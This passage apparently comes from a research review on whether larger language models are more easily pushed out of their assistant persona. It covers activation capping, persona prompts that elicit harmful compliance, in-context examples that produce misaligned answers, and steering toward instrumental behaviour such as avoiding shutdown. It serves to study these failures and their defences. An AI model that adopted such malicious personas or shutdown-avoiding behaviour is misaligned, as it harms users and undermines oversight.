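where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis. With a minimum of 10, an activation at 7 moves up to 10 and one at 12 stays where it is. They set the minimum near the average position of ordinary assistant answers and applied it at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

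They tested this on prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum based on this trade-off, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

The evidence on drift in ordinary conversations is a handful of cases. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, and Qwen stopped endorsing a user's delusions. Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress in a conversation where, without the limit, it had encouraged the user. The limit reduces movement along the axis by construction, so only the change in the answers is informative.

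The prompts stayed the same, so the 60% reduction suggests that they work partly through the axis. The remaining harmful answers may have another cause. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Llama and Mistral models. Steering along an empathy direction moved both the activations and the empathy scores, but persona prompts could change the scores a lot while moving the activations less along that direction.

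### Does the effect grow with size?

Lu and colleagues needed 4 components to capture 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. That would mean personas are spread over more directions in larger models, contrary to the hypothesis. But Llama was the most likely to take on a new identity when they steered the models away from the assistant. Neither result can be attributed to size, because each model comes from a different family. All three models drifted from the assistant persona, including Llama, which sometimes recovers when steered towards unrelated topics.

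Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, compared models of different sizes within model families, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes and used questionnaires to track changes in personality. They concluded that larger models drift more. Two of the ten main topics in the small models' answers were about being an AI. The medium and large models had no such topic in their top ten, but each group had one about mothers.

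Larger models seem to leave the assistant persona more readily here, but the questions are written for someone with a human life, so a model that talks about its mother is also giving the kind of answer that fits the question. Choi and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results can't show whether the larger models moved further along a persona direction.

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (November 2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues gave six models statements of principle that expressed a trait, then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. They scored each model by roughly how far its answers shifted, as a share of the whole scale, so a rise from 60% to 80% agreement with the trait counts as 0.2. More advanced models shifted further and levelled off after fewer statements. The researchers thought "better internal representations" probably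 explained this, but didn't measure them. They also suggested a link with the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

The "more advanced" models were not always the larger ones. One statement in favour of a trait shifted Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22, but IBM's Granite 13B by only 0.12. Within families, the average shift rose with size, from 0.05 to 0.12 between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Granite models and from 0.10 to 0.23 between two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3. But one statement against a trait moved both Granite models about equally. A model that has already moved a long way can also level off early just because it has less of the scale left.

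Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 on instrumental convergence, a behaviour closer to a flip. It is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Hoscilowicz added to each test scenario a short text that either encouraged or forbade this behaviour. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the rates of the behaviour under the two kinds of text.

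| Version of Qwen3 | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.4 | 34.7 |
| Instruct | 67.6 | 78.9 |
| Thinking | 71.8 | 69.0 |

The larger model responded more strongly only in the Instruct version. With the encouraging text, its rate of instrumental behaviour was 82%, compared with 72% for the smaller model. These percentages fit 71 scored answers for each model, so the difference is seven answers and could be due to chance. The models' sizes are also hard to compare, because the 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, and its hidden dimension is lower than the smaller model's (2,048 compared with 2,560).

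### Misalignment from examples in the prompt

A few examples of bad advice in a prompt can produce misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, much as fine-tuning does. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put examples of risky financial advice and reckless sports advice in prompts, then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers after eight financial examples presented as the assistant's own earlier answers.

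| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B and 72B | 0% |

The rate of misaligned answers showed no upward trend with size in Qwen2.5, the only model family compared at different sizes. The 72-billion-parameter model gave no misaligned answers even with 64 or 128 examples. Rates this low make a trend hard to detect, but they count against the prediction that models that flip easily under fine-tuning also flip easily under a prompt, because Qwen2.5-32B flipped when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned it on risky financial advice.

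More examples didn't make Gemini worse, either. Its rate was about 40% with two, four or eight financial examples, 27% with 16, and 8% to 14% with 32 or more. Gemini refused more often in the longer contexts, perhaps because the pattern became more obvious. The simple belief model predicts the opposite, since each added example should be further evidence for the malicious persona. But Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the choice of examples or the length of the prompt might explain the fall.

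### Better at following instructions?

Prompts may move larger models out of their assistant persona more easily because larger models are better at following prompts, regardless of the geometry of their personas. Miehling and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that larger models are better at learning tasks from context. That advantage would apply equally to harmless tasks and malicious roles.

The results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation well. When they presented the same harmful advice to Gemini as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. In a stricter test on unrelated questions, adding an instruction to continue the documents' style and attitude raised the rate to 54%. With the same instruction and safe documents, the rate was 0%. Adding a system message to treat the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56% to 0%. Liu and colleagues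 acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts the difference in rates between harmful and safe documents.

Skill at following instructions isn't a complete explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also have it but gave no misaligned answers. Safety training can evidently teach a model which parts of its context to follow. Grok made such a distinction when Liu and colleagues told it to continue the pattern of bad financial advice. Its answers were misaligned 35% of the time if the advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but only 1% of the time if the advice appeared as the output of a software tool.

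If larger models are better at following instructions, they should also respond more to protective instructions. In Hoscilowicz's experiment, when the prompt forbade instrumental behaviour, the smaller Instruct model still showed it in 4.2% of answers and the larger one in 2.8%. That is a difference of one answer, which is almost no support for the prediction.

Liu and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and found that they moved along a particular direction when the prompt combined harmful advice with an instruction to continue it. But adding this direction didn't produce misaligned answers, and subtracting it worked no better than subtracting unrelated directions, so the direction marks the prompt's effect but hasn't been shown to cause it.

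### Separating the two explanations

A test would have to separate how far a prompt moves the activations from how much a given movement changes behaviour. Suppose the same prompt makes 10% of a small model's answers misaligned and 30% of a large model's. If the prompt moves both models halfway from the assistant to a malicious persona, the same movement changes the large model's behaviour more. But suppose it moves the large model halfway and the small model only a quarter of the way, and steering the small model to the halfway point also makes 30% of its answers misaligned. Then the two models are equally easy to flip at that distance, and the large model gives more misaligned answers because the prompt moves it further.

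Sharper concepts could also increase the movement, because a model has to recognise a persona in the prompt before it can adopt it. But if larger models were better at following harmless instructions about format or topic by a similar margin, a general improvement in following instructions could explain the result without sharper personas. Limiting movement along the persona direction while keeping the prompt unchanged would show how much of the prompt's effect does not depend on that direction.

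Lu and colleagues combined most of these measurements, but with only one model from each family. Repeating them at several sizes of one family could be done without hundreds of characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts, each run once as the assistant and once as one of four characters, such as a talking dog.
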